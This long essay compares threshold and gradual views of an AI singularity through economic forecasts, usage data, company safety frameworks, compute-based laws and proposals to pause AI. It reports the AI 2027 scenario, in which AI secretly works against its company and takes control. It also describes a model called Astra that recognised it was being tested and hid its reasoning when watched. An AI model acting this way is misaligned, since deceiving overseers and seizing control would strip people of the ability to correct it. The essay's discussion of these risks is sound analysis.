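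Both papers give the automation of AI research, on its own, less importance than the threshold view does. Trammell and Korinek, who survey models of transformative AI, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it without automated production. A forecast that automated research will make ordinary employment collapse therefore depends on the research quickly producing machines that can do ordinary jobs, including physical ones.

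### Many small thresholds

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, took a middle position in November 2026. He thinks AI's abilities can improve smoothly without the economy changing smoothly, because a technology becomes worth adopting for a particular use only once it is useful enough. Productivity in that use then rises very quickly and levels off fairly quickly. Smith says each invention therefore creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities".

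This could explain how some workplaces can change rapidly while national figures change very little. In another Noahpinion post, Smith calls AGI "certainly here" and adds that "the world remains much the same".

Whether many local thresholds add up to a gradual change depends on how close together they come. Suppose each industry adopts AI when it becomes cheaper than its workers, and the break-even price is 1,000 times higher for the most expensive labour than for the cheapest. Adoption across all the industries would then take about ten years if the price of AI halves every year, but only three if it falls tenfold every year. An explosion in AI research could therefore turn Smith's many small thresholds into something close to one large one, except where a licence or a law matters more than the price.

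Smith's historical example is electricity. Economists have long held that factories took decades to benefit from it because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tests this with data on American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and further away. If cheap electricity mattered, the power-intensive industries should have pulled ahead mainly in the counties near the plants.

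By 1920, the productivity advantage of an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use over one at the 25th had grown about 10 percent faster within 70 kilometres of a power plant than farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries near the plants were using more capital and had reorganized their workforces. Comparing industries without regard to location shows the familiar long delay, because electricity was not yet cheap in most places.

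This supports Smith on speed, though 10 percent over about two decades is far from a singularity. Employment grew in industries with small firms but not in those with large ones, which the authors attribute to large firms' greater power to keep prices high instead of expanding output. Overall, electricity seems to have created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new jobs paid less on balance.

Smith also cites *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* (2005), in which Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw studied computer-controlled machines. They chose one narrow industry, the manufacture of valves for pipes, so that differences between products would not distort their comparisons. They visited five plants and surveyed many more. The new machines reduced the time needed to set up a job, run it and inspect the result. At one plant, a typical product needed seven machines in 1980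 but only two by 2002.

The machines also made it cheaper to switch between products, so the plants moved from long runs of standard valves to small batches of customized ones. As a result, they needed more skilled workers. The technology changed the work before it replaced workers, and many economists hope AI will do the same in offices.

The valve industry is a less clear example of a threshold than electricity. Its machines took instructions from punched paper tape in the 1970s, and easier controls became standard only around 2003. Each improvement may have paid off quickly in the plant that bought it, but the industry improved in many steps over about thirty years.

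### Forecasts of growth under slow and fast AI

Published forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by more than the evidence can justify. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 percent higher than without AI under Acemoglu's forecast and about 7 percent higher under Aghion and Bunel's.

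At the fast end, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger found much of a talk by Jones sensible but thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest effects over the next decade | Under 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
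| Aghion and Bunel | Larger effects over the same decade | 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | AI continues the history of automation | Growth of 2.5 percent in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The whole economy improves like the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10 percent in 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Machines do every task within 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18 percent, after wages collapse |
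| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes much earlier than in Jones's scenarios | Growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 |

The rows are different kinds of forecast. Acemoglu estimates what will probably happen, while Korinek and Suh work out what would follow from a date they took from Hinton. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. Jones and Tonetti's numbers are also provisional. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor gives growth in the fastest case as 13 percent in 2040, but the late March draft had just under 10 percent.

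Coey thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as a serious limit on growth, and the comparison of the two models supports this. Economists can point to two centuries in which machines took over one task after another and wages rose. But people always had other tasks left to do, so the historical record can't show what happens when none are left.

### What would count against each view

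If the gap for young workers widened from 19 to 25 percent next year while total employment did not fall, that would be consistent with both views.

Evidence against the gradual view would have to show a broad and quick change. For example, experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI could start to fall behind, as young ones have, across many occupations within a year or two. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures, should show this fairly early. A recession could produce a similar pattern, so output would also have to be growing unusually fast.

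Pay in the jobs that AI can't do would be especially informative. While labour remains scarce, those jobs should pay better as AI takes over the rest, because they become the weak links that limit output. If pay fell even for electricians and nurses while output boomed, this would suggest that displaced workers were competing for the jobs that remain, as they do in the lower rows of the wage table.

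Employment figures can be evidence against the threshold view only after AI has taken over AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is likely to happen in 2027. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse within about three years. If AI takes over the research in 2027 but jobs, wages and growth are all still close to their old trends in 2031, the people who expected a rapid transformation will have been wrong about its speed or about the importance of the threshold. If AI has not taken over the research by then, the same figures will be evidence only against predictions of an early date.

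On Smith's view, productivity should jump soon after an industry adopts AI and then level off, with different industries jumping in different years. This prediction would be wrong if firms that adopted AI improved only slowly even where it was clearly cheaper than people, or if nearly every industry jumped at once. Researchers could adapt the method Fiszbein and colleagues used and compare similar industries in places where AI became cheap or legal to use at different times.

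## What each view forecasts for daily life

A threshold may show up in life outside work even later than in wages. Companies use their newest AI systems internally for months before releasing them, and much of a household's day is spent on physical tasks such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. The two views can therefore agree about what most people will notice in the next year or two and still disagree completely about the next decade.

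### Altman's dated predictions

In his June 2025 essay, Altman attached years to three of his predictions, so it is possible to check them.

| Year | Prediction | Record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work | Right for programming, early for most consumers |
| 2026 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" (likely) | Right for mathematics |
| 2027 | Robots that do tasks in the real world (possible) | Not yet due |

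Altman wrote that such agents had already arrived in 2025, so his prediction for that year was partly a report. His example was computer programming, where Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was by then designing new algorithms. Consumers waited longer for agents that work without being prompted. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 and added them to its $20-a-month plan in December. A dot can watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites on its own remote computer and buy things.

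If Patel is right that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, the prediction for that year came true. But a household would hardly notice this kind of insight. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned on his blog, TheZvi, that Google DeepMind had formally proved key security properties of the messaging app Signal. Such a proof may matter a great deal to Signal's users, but it doesn't change what they see when they use the app.

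Altman said only that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027, and a robot vacuum cleaner already does that. A reader commenting on *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* suggests a better test, in which someone calls a plumber and five drones arrive with a plumbing snake and fix the problem in under half an hour.

Altman also wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did all of this in 1000 BCE, and that the claim means little more than that people will be alive. He is right that it can't help anyone choose between the two views, since it would be true of nearly any future that people survive. Altman says in his next sentence that in other very important ways the 2030s will probably be unlike any earlier time.

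### An ordinary life in a threshold scenario

Mowshowitz says Altman's timeline looks like an "AI 2028", only a year behind the best-known threshold scenario. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a leading AI company whose systems take over AI research during 2027. They also describe what people outside the company see, which for a long time is much less dramatic. The table follows the darker of their two endings.

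| Date in the scenario | Inside the AI company | In ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI roughly doubles the pace of software research | AI takes some jobs and creates others; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| Mid-2027 | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | New apps appear everywhere; a tenth of Americans call an AI a close friend |
| December 2027 | AI is secretly working against the company | The holiday season is cheerful and the economy is booming |
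| 2028 | AI has nearly complete control of the company's computers | People lose jobs but are content; new medicines arrive every week |
| 2029 | AI systems secretly serve their own goals | Most people live on a generous basic income; most diseases have cures |

In one ending, people are cheerful in December, but it is "probably the last month" in which they could still have kept control of their future. They die in 2030. In the other ending, people slow down in time and stay in charge.

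The public gets some warning. In October 2027 a newspaper reveals that the company's AI may be out of control, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. But in their own homes and streets, people would see mainly better software. The physical economy changes later. *Introducing AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving by early 2028 and most of the economy automated by about 2029.

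Even then, putting a robot in every home would take longer. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, it would take nearly 11 years to supply one to each of the roughly 130 million American households, even if every robot went to a household. If output doubled each year, it would take about three and a half years. In the scenario, though, most of the new capacity goes into building more factories.

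Some of the scenario's details for mid-2027 can already be compared with life in late 2026. In the scenario, studios make polished video games in a month. Mowshowitz, who is optimistic about AI's help with games, expected in November 2026 that a big-budget game would still take a top team about six months. The scenario's figure for friendship with AI may also be some way off, at least in Britain, where surveys suggest that about 4 percent of adults feel emotionally connected to an AI character. This comparison is rough because the surveys asked a different question in a different country.

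AI 2027 presents its dates as uncertain estimates. Its authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that year's changes could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or quickly.

### How much a calm 2027 would show

In November 2026, Mowshowitz advised preparing both for the world to "go crazy in 2027" and for reaching 2029 with things looking mostly normal. This is reasonable for anyone who gives both outcomes a real chance. A family could, for example, keep some savings easy to withdraw while still planning for a child's education.

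He expects critics to say that a calm 2027 discredits everyone who thought it might be the decisive year. He thinks those people should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton's at 99 percent.

Suppose someone with the threshold view puts the chance of an obvious upheaval in daily life during 2027 at 25 percent, and someone with the gradual view puts it at 2 percent. A reader who starts out undecided between them should be 57 percent confident in the gradual view after a calm year, or 93 percent confident in the threshold view after an upheaval.

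Three calm years in a row, with the same yearly chances, would raise confidence in the gradual view to 69 percent. This works only if forecasters give their chances in advance, because someone who moves the upheaval back a year each December can never be wrong. The calm of 2025 and 2026 is almost no evidence for either view, since both predicted it. In another scenario, *A Medium Scenario*, the AI advances of 2025 have "basically no effect on ordinary people", partly because most can't or don't care to tell a better model's reasoning from a worse one's.

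### How wonders become routine

Altman explains the calm mainly by people's tendency to stop noticing what they have grown used to. He describes people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel, and others who went from admiring a small computer program to asking when AI would create a whole company.

People get used to what AI can do, which makes them poor judges of how far it has come, but they may still notice when the pace of progress changes. Suppose AI's ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and people expect it to perform as it did six months ago. It will always be 5 points better than they expect, whether it has reached 50 points or 500. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, the gap widens to 10 and people are more surprised. So a long gradual change could feel uneventful throughout, while an explosion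 should feel more and more surprising, at least to people who use up-to-date systems.

Mowshowitz thinks people haven't yet worked out how to use the AI they have, and says they only tell themselves that they are used to it. He says even he had not found time to explore everything the best models of mid-2025 could do. If he is right, daily life could change a good deal without further technical progress, as people discover uses for the AI they already have.

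Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that cannot fall. The six-month results also depend on people who joined between mid-October and the end of November 2025, since the data stop in May 2026. The increases may reflect new users learning what ChatGPT could do, but the product was also improving.

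Habituation is easier to observe in shopping. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect people to refuse at first to let AI agents buy things unsupervised, then to find it normal for small purchases. In December 2026, OpenAI's dots still asked the user to confirm every payment, and only paying subscribers in the United States could use the payment service. If people start letting an agent reorder groceries without asking, they may soon forget they ever worried about it.

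### How many people use AI, and for what

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid, or about one in twelve. The earlier figures come from a list in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

| Weekly users of ChatGPT | Announced | Months taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | November 2023 | |
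| 200 million | August 2024 | 9 |
| 400 million | February 2025 | 6 |
| 800 million | October 2025 | 8 |
| Over 1.2 billion | September–October 2026 | Not yet doubled by December, after 14 months |

The doubling times don't keep getting shorter, as they would in hyperbolic growth. But this is only weak evidence about AI itself, because the number of users has to level off as ChatGPT runs out of people to reach. Growth was also uneven. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months in the autumn of 2026, as many as in the previous ten months.

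A count of weekly users also doesn't measure how much they use ChatGPT. In its published research, OpenAI counts anyone who sends one message in seven days as active. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts traffic in July 2025 at 2.5 billion prompts a day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, so the average was fewer than four prompts per user per day. In June 2025 Altman had listed "talking to AI all day" among the things most people were not yet doing, and the average user was still far from that a month later.

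ChatGPT's total doesn't include people who rely on a rival such as Claude, or who read an AI-written answer at the top of a search page. OpenAI's more detailed data on individual accounts exclude under-18s, company accounts and its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that, without company accounts and Codex, the data probably understate business and technical use.

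*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that messages from individual accounts were split about equally between work and other uses in June 2024, but that by July 2025 about 73 percent were unrelated to work. The most common requests were for practical guidance and help with writing, at 28 percent each, followed by information at 21 percent. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as elsewhere, where they still mostly asked it questions.

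Surveys include people whom company data leave out. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* reported that 81 percent of British children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64 percent of adults. About a third of the children who used chatbots, or 28 percent of all children in that age group, did so every day. A quarter of the adult users had used chatbots for medical advice, 12 percent for personal advice, and 8 percent for help with their mental health.

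Measuring the time people spend with AI would be more informative than counting its users, because that time must come from something else. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* comes closest to such a measure. British adults spend about 72 minutes a day on news, and 26 of those minutes go through search engines, social media, video sites, news aggregators and AI combined, so AI's own share must be smaller. A regular diary survey, in which people record each hour of their day, would show whether AI was replacing television, time with friends or sleep.

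### Robots at home and medicines for patients

The threshold and gradual views both predict that AI will have a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, so this forecast doesn't distinguish them. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 82 percent of the experts expected this.

The pace of household robotics would be more revealing. Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, after which robots dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Factories making 10,000 household robots a month would reach a million a month in six or seven years if output doubled every year, or in 20 months if it doubled every three months. Fast growth from a small start wouldn't establish a threshold, because many new products grow quickly at first. Sales normally slow as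 a market fills, so if the doubling time kept shrinking when output was already in the millions, that would be much stronger evidence.

On the gradual view, companies would develop household robots one chore at a time, and a robot that folds laundry would not soon be able to cook. On the threshold view, a software update could enable robots already in people's homes to do many new chores within months.

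Medical treatments will change later, because trials have to follow patients over time. Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and another eight to test it and get it approved. If AI cut the search to one month in 2027, patients would still wait until about 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much shorter wait and forecast new medicines every week in 2028, although even they call the approval process "excruciatingly slow".

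The number of drugs entering their first human trials should rise years before patients benefit. If that number jumped in 2028 but pharmacies sold much the same drugs in 2030, AI would have transformed the research while testing and approval held back the treatments. If neither changed, the forecast of a sudden transformation in medicine would have been wrong even about laboratory research.

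## How institutions prepare for a threshold or for gradual change

People who write rules for AI have to guess what kind of change is coming, whereas drug regulators know roughly what a trial should look like and can use the same procedure for each new medicine. If rule-writers expect a threshold, they can set a level in advance and require drastic action when a model reaches it. If they expect gradual change, regular checks and small corrections make more sense. By late 2026, companies and governments had both kinds of rule in force, sometimes in the same document.

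### Levels that trigger action

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for several dangers, including AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research by itself. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt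 further development" if its technology outgrows its safeguards.

The Critical level is close to a company rule based on the threshold view. But its test of pace could trigger late. If each generation takes four weeks, waiting three months to see whether the pace lasts would allow three more generations. Companies also set different thresholds, so the same pace could require one company to act while another remains free to continue. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is far short of OpenAI's fivefold test but, in Cotra's view, already crosses Anthropic's own threshold.

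Companies can also rewrite their levels. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its rivals.

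OpenAI applied such rules to its Astra model in the summer of 2026. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI found that the model was extremely good at hacking and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The safety testers then found that about half the time, Astra recognized that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Reaching a named level slowed the company down, but nobody had a reliable test for deciding when to start again.

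### Laws triggered by training compute

Legislators often use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate because they can measure it before anyone agrees on what a model can do. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has presumed that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk. Their developers must assess the risks and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that number.

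Compute becomes a worse measure of capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then in three years developers could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with about 1.25 × 10^25, which is below California's line but still above the EU's. A year later, the compute needed would be below the EU's line too. Rodriguez compares a compute threshold to limiting a car's fuel while engineers build more efficient engines.

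The problem is greater if AI research starts to speed itself up through better software alone. A company might then build much more capable models with the same compute as before, so it would cross no new compute threshold at the moment that is decisive on the threshold view. The law would probably already cover the company, but only with the duties that apply to every model above the existing threshold.

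Congress Docket reports that S. 2938, a bill before the US Senate, would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, but would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition for Congress to approve. This process might be sensible if AI methods change over several years, but it would be too slow for an intelligence explosion that lasted six months.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

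OpenAI and Microsoft once had an agreement that made billions of dollars depend on a threshold. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

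A contract that depends on AGI needs a more precise definition of it. According to documents reported in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor sign of it, since Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly by selling advertisements.

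The companies changed the process again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights. Microsoft would also have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now run to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so for those rights a fixed date replaced the AGI threshold.

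Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have dropped the rest of the AGI clause in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's own licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, though he is relying on a public summary, not the contract.

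When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. If the payments came to $10 billion a year, each year of disagreement about the date would have been worth $10 billion. The contract now uses fixed dates, so the companies avoid this dispute and its terms don't depend on whether AGI arrives suddenly, slowly or not at all.

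### Rules for gradual change

Rules for gradual change don't depend on identifying a decisive moment. California's law is an example, even though it uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers. Large developers must review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

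Such reports let officials notice a trend that no single incident reveals, but they are much less useful if the change happens within weeks. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. If a company then had 15 days to report, officials could remain uninformed for about a month. At the pace described in OpenAI's Critical test, that is long enough to develop a new generation of models.

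Regular outside checks on AI developers are still mostly proposals in the United States. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes a role for independent organizations that would verify developers' work, but the bill is only a draft. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for companies to share models with the government before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

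Support for workers already depends on regular labour data. Federal money for retraining goes to the states under a formula that counts their unemployed and long-term unemployed. The permanent Extended Benefits programme pays unemployed people for up to 13 extra weeks when their state meets a set trigger. The basic trigger is met when at least 5 percent of the workers covered by unemployment insurance are claiming benefits and this rate is at least 20 percent above its average in the same season of the previous two years.

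This rule was made for recessions, and a slow rise in unemployment can fail to trigger it. If the rate climbed from 4.5 percent to 4.95 and then 5.45, it would exceed 5 percent but be only about 15 percent above the average of the two earlier years. Extra payments would not start unless the state had adopted another trigger, such as a flat rate of 6 percent. The rate might not count the young people whose employment has fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, since someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. A government that expected gradual change would need to add measures of hiring and long-term decline to these triggers.

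In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base all their policy recommendations on the expectation of gradual change. They recommend resilience, by which they mean improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their proposals include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, training officials who understand AI, and using AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then harm everyone who depended on it.

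Much of this preparation would be useful whether the singularity is a threshold event or a gradual change. A hospital that can work without its computer system is safer from both an ordinary hacker and an AI that has escaped its test environment. But resilience only helps if people can recover and try again. If a threshold leads to a permanent loss of control, they won't be able to use what they learn from the accident.

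### Would slowing down achieve anything?

In November 2026, Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion that slowing AI would do little good if a threshold exists. In his example, halving the rate of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.

Smith thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if people became frightened enough, but he rules out a complete halt. He cites Vinge's 1993 argument that automation is so useful in business and war that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He also doesn't expect the extra time to make AI safe. Research on making AI do what people want might catch up if AI improved steadily, but he expects it to fall behind immediately during an intelligence explosion, leaving the superintelligent AI to decide what AI should want.

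Christiano wants to use the extra time differently, to give companies the ability to stop when they reach the dangerous stage, which may still come. By Wiblin's summary, he thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have "the security, governance, and risk management to hit the brakes later when it counts".

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how long the preparations take. If an explosion is two years away at full speed and it would take three years to secure the leading laboratories and set up inspections, halving the pace gives four years, which leaves one to spare. If the preparations take ten years, four isn't enough. So Smith's conclusion doesn't follow from his arithmetic alone. He also needs to show that people would waste the time, or that no preparation would work at the threshold.

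The Korea Times lists three things to build during a slowdown: ways to detect secret AI development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents with plans for a crisis. It also estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90 percent. That makes a temporary halt look more feasible than Vinge's argument implies, although it would be hard to verify that neither government was cheating.

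The security work is meant to stop rivals from stealing a paused company's models. According to TheZvi's account of Christiano's interview with Patel, a model running across several large cloud services cannot be protected from a hostile state. A model that the company used only internally might be easier to protect. Companies would therefore waste some of the extra time for security if they kept spreading their best models around the world.

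There is also a case for slowing down before AI takes over the research. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's automated researchers worked five times as fast as people do now, the same pause would put it five months behind at today's pace. Companies would therefore find it hardest to pause when pausing mattered most. This is a reason to agree early on rules that bind all of them.

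She compares two ways for governments to do it. They could require a company to prove that it can control a model once the model reaches a dangerous level. This delays development no longer than necessary, but the dangerous model already exists by then, and the experience with Astra suggests that the proof may not be reliable. They could instead cap the compute used to train any one model and raise the cap slowly. This would slow progress before models reach a dangerous level, but the cap would become less effective as methods improved.

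Waiting for progress to slow by itself is unlikely to help. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees no evidence of a natural slowdown in the next four years, even though the present pace can't last forever.

Smith's best point is that Christiano's plan still needs something close to the halt that he considers impossible. Better security and inspections make a halt easier, but companies and governments would still have to notice the danger in time and agree to stop, perhaps within weeks. Christiano doubts that today's risk assessment methods would detect the danger. His argument is a good reason to start developing such methods now, but it gives less assurance that they would work.

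Smith also says that an explosion may not be much more dangerous than the fast progress already under way, since AI will become superhuman at most things in a few years anyway. If so, the security and governance that Christiano wants would be needed even without a threshold, and more time to build them would be useful.

### When expectation itself causes the break

The two arguments treat the threshold as something that happens to society. Jedlička describes a "social singularity" that can come before the technological one, defining it as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". People come to believe that the threshold is near or inevitable, and act on that belief strongly enough to redirect AI's development, use or governance. Protests and slow regulation don't count unless they become powerful enough to do this.

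This could happen years before the technology reaches the threshold. It could also happen instead of the threshold, if frightened voters and governments stopped the research. Or the warnings could fail and the singularity could follow anyway. Jedlička imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it.

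His historical examples are not a close match. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but both groups were reacting to machines already in use. Human cloning is a better precedent. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person, because the cloning of a sheep had made it seem possible. So expectation can lead to a ban, though cloning people offered far less money and military power than AI does.

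A bill introduced in March 2026 would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites an earlier call to pause AI training that raises the question of whether people should build minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also cites a call by Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

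Industry leaders joined in later. In September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how companies and governments should pace AI development, days after one of his researchers resigned over the risk to humanity. The Korea Times reports that others quickly agreed. "Pacing the Frontier", an industry letter from the same year, took its title from the same idea. Essays and letters can prepare the way for a social singularity, but they meet Jedlička's definition only when somebody acts differently because of them.

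Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying that it would also halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". People who hold the threshold view expect the intelligence explosion to begin at almost exactly the point when AI gains that capacity.

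The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had trouble saying where the threshold lies. The 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor might have argued that this covered Astra, which OpenAI released the same day. The later version defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This is closer to what people usually mean by the word, but a court would still have to decide how many domains count as "most".

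Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One of them, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

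These events were not a social singularity by Jedlička's definition, because the bills had not become law and companies had not abandoned superintelligence. OpenAI's pause over Astra redirected its work for a few weeks, but OpenAI was responding to a measured hacking ability, not to an expected singularity. The sponsors' case for the ban was also mixed, since their announcement relied heavily on hacking that AI systems had already done.

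If the bill passed, or if the United States and China agreed to stop automating AI research, Jedlička's idea would have much better support. Spending is a harder case. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars partly because they expect transformative AI, and this spending has clearly changed how AI develops. Jedlička allows that expectation can speed up a technology as well as delay it. But if both an investment boom and a ban count as signs of a social singularity, he needs to say how large or sudden a response has to be. Otherwise almost any strong reaction to AI would confirm the idea.

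A successful ban would also make the dispute about thresholds harder to settle. If governments stopped AI research in 2027 and life in 2030 was calm, people who expected gradual change could say there had never been a threshold, while people who expected a threshold could say the ban had prevented it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying in advance what they expect with and without a ban.

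### What each mistake would cost

| Mistake | Main costs | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a threshold that never comes | Delayed medicines and products; more power for governments and a few approved companies | Fairly good, since governments can lift the limits, but people who needed the delayed medicines may have died |
| Preparing for gradual change when a threshold comes | Reports and retraining that arrive too late; at worst, permanent loss of control | Poor, if people can no longer stop the AI |

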